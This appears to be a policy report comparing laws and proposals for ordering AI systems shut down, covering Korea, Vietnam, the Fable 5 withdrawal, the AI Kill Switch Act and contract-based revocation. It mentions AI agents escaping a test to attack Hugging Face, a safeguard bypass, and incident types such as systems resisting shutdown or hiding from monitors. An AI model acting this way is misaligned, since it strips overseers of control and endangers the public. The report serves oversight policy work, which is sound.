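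**Korea and Vietnam** both let officials demand that someone stop a running system, but they divide the responsibility differently.

| | Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand a stop | The head of any central government agency | The competent state agencies |
| When | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | When necessary after a serious incident |
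| Who must act | Whichever developer, user or provider receives the request, unless it has good cause to refuse | Developers and providers, who must fix, suspend or recall the system even without an order |
| Duty to build a shutdown function | None, though the science minister may recommend one | None stated |

Korea's trigger for a shutdown request is the clearer of the two and doesn't depend on the company's judgement. False refunds would not meet it, because they threaten money. But so many agencies may make the request that none is clearly responsible for it, and the company that receives it may have no shutdown function to activate. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only as a subject for research funding.

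Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is better suited to an emergency because it requires the firms with technical control to act without waiting for officials to understand the problem. During a transitional period, the authority can also demand the suspension of systems that were already running when the law took effect if it determines that they risk serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Perez calls the law's division of duties the most complete in any national law he surveyed, though it too does not specify the order of the steps or the conditions for a restart.

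### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-known government-ordered stop of an AI model so far relied on none of these laws. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

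The department used an unpublished export-control directive. It cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process.

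The restart was more orderly than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. The government had begun to loosen its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Access resumed on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July. Each stage was tied to evidence, much as in the staged restart of the refund service. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this step.

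This shutdown was technically easy because one company, Anthropic, controlled access to both models. It still affected far more people than the order named, because the only control Anthropic could use in time was broader than the order required. It also stopped only the models. If the refund service's planner had used Fable, the planner would have stopped making decisions after the withdrawal, but the worker would have kept paying the 40 queued jobs. A government that orders such a shutdown needs to know what the company's customers' agents are doing when the model becomes unavailable, and the directive's short deadline left little time to find out.

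### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law in the United States specifically empowers anyone to halt a running AI system. The bill that has gone furthest towards one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed. Its text, in the sponsors' draft of 13 July, covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, or a product that incorporates one.
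- It offers that technology to others, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days. The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

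- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance itself, for example by audit or inspection. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

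The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service.

The bill's definition of an incident also fits poorly with the case that prompted it. All four kinds of incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could dispute the order when speed mattered most.

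The bill would not cover most of the refund service either. The retailer would not meet the revenue test, and a shutdown order could not be sent to the payment provider or to a cloud company acting as a host. Perez adds that the Secretary could act only after an incident, even if serious harm were clearly imminent.

### Support, objections and related proposals

Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that Lieu called the bill "urgent, common sense legislation" for a model that has escaped its guardrails. According to one endorsement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. According to another, developers who can stop their agents will release them faster and win customers from those who can't.

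The main practical objection is that an order could interrupt businesses that depend on a model, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill would make the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and it suggests moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It doesn't require the Secretary to consider that risk for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate. Perez found no existing duty on hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to work without AI, and he proposes one that would guarantee a minimum service. Without such a duty, officials may hesitate to order a necessary shutdown because too much depends on the model.

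Critics also fear misuse. The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown, and a court can review the order, so Charles (2026) overstates the power in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by describing the bill as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". But the worry has some basis, because the definition's provisions on concealment and loss of control are loose. Neither requires actual harm, and many ordinary malfunctions involve a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find such a case, and the company would stay shut down while it appealed. An expiry date, as Perez proposes for emergency orders, would limit the damage.

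A further objection is that a shutdown order may not be feasible, because stopping an escaped agent may require several firms to act. Feldgoise and colleagues add that interventions differ in political as well as technical feasibility. An official with the legal power to close a data centre may still be unable to give the order because of the collateral damage it would cause.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. By early October it was with a subcommittee and had not become law. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal, alongside Senate bill S. 5417 and another House bill from Representative Kean.

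California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious incidents, but these laws give the offices that receive the reports no power to stop anything.

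Courts can also intervene, though usually more slowly. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A judgment could change how OpenAI runs future tests, but it would come too late to stop those already run.

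The UK government has rejected a kill switch. Perez found that the country had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### A binding plan or revocable authority

Perez proposes that the law require a shutdown plan before deployment that binds every party needed to carry out the shutdown. He would also let the responsible agency order compute providers, model hosts and the gateways between agents and tools to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming.

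For the refund service, such a plan might contain the following duties.

| Firm | Duty during a breach | Evidence it must return |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Fence payments, then send signed orders to the others | The order, with its time and the retired epoch number |
| Payment provider | Block the old key within ten minutes | A signed list of every payment it accepted before the block |
| Cloud company | Copy memory and logs, then stop the servers when the retailer confirms that the database has closed | The copies, and a record of when each server stopped |
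| Model provider | Refuse requests from the retailer's agents | A list of requests still in progress at the cutoff |

The plan's main advantage is that it sets the sequence in which components shut down. If the cloud company responded to the breach by immediately shutting down its servers, it would erase the agents' memory and cut off the replies to the 3 outstanding payments. The plan also settles in advance who may order a shutdown, so nobody has to argue about it while refunds are going out.

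Perez illustrates the weakness of voluntary arrangements with Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it, but a participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A shutdown plan can also fail because it becomes outdated as soon as an agent starts using a new tool. A law may not bind a foreign supplier. Authorizing more people to order a shutdown also gives attackers more people to impersonate.

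*Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes a contract-based approach: registering every agent and tying it to a legally responsible person. Software would check each of the agent's actions against machine-readable contracts and the law in force at the time. Revoking the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch". If the retailer revoked the refund worker's authority, any firm that checked the registry would have grounds to refuse the worker's next request, and would know who was liable if the firm accepted it.

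This could work much faster than an official order, and no official would need to understand the system. But the proposal lists participants outside the framework as a limit and testing in practice as an open question. A firm that doesn't check the registry would still accept the worker's requests. Revocation also ends permission for future actions, but it doesn't settle the 3 payments or determine which component should stop first.

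The retailer could start by writing the duties in the table into its contracts with suppliers and making revocation the trigger for them. A large payment provider may refuse special terms for one small customer. In that case, a statute could impose the same duty on every provider.

Contracts may not be enough to force a shutdown when the firm that should stop its system doesn't want to. A retailer, for example, can revoke its own agents' authority, but it may prefer to keep a profitable system running while it harms customers. Its suppliers may have no right to intervene, and its customers have no contract with the model or cloud provider. In that case, only a public authority with power over the firms that control the system could order the shutdown.
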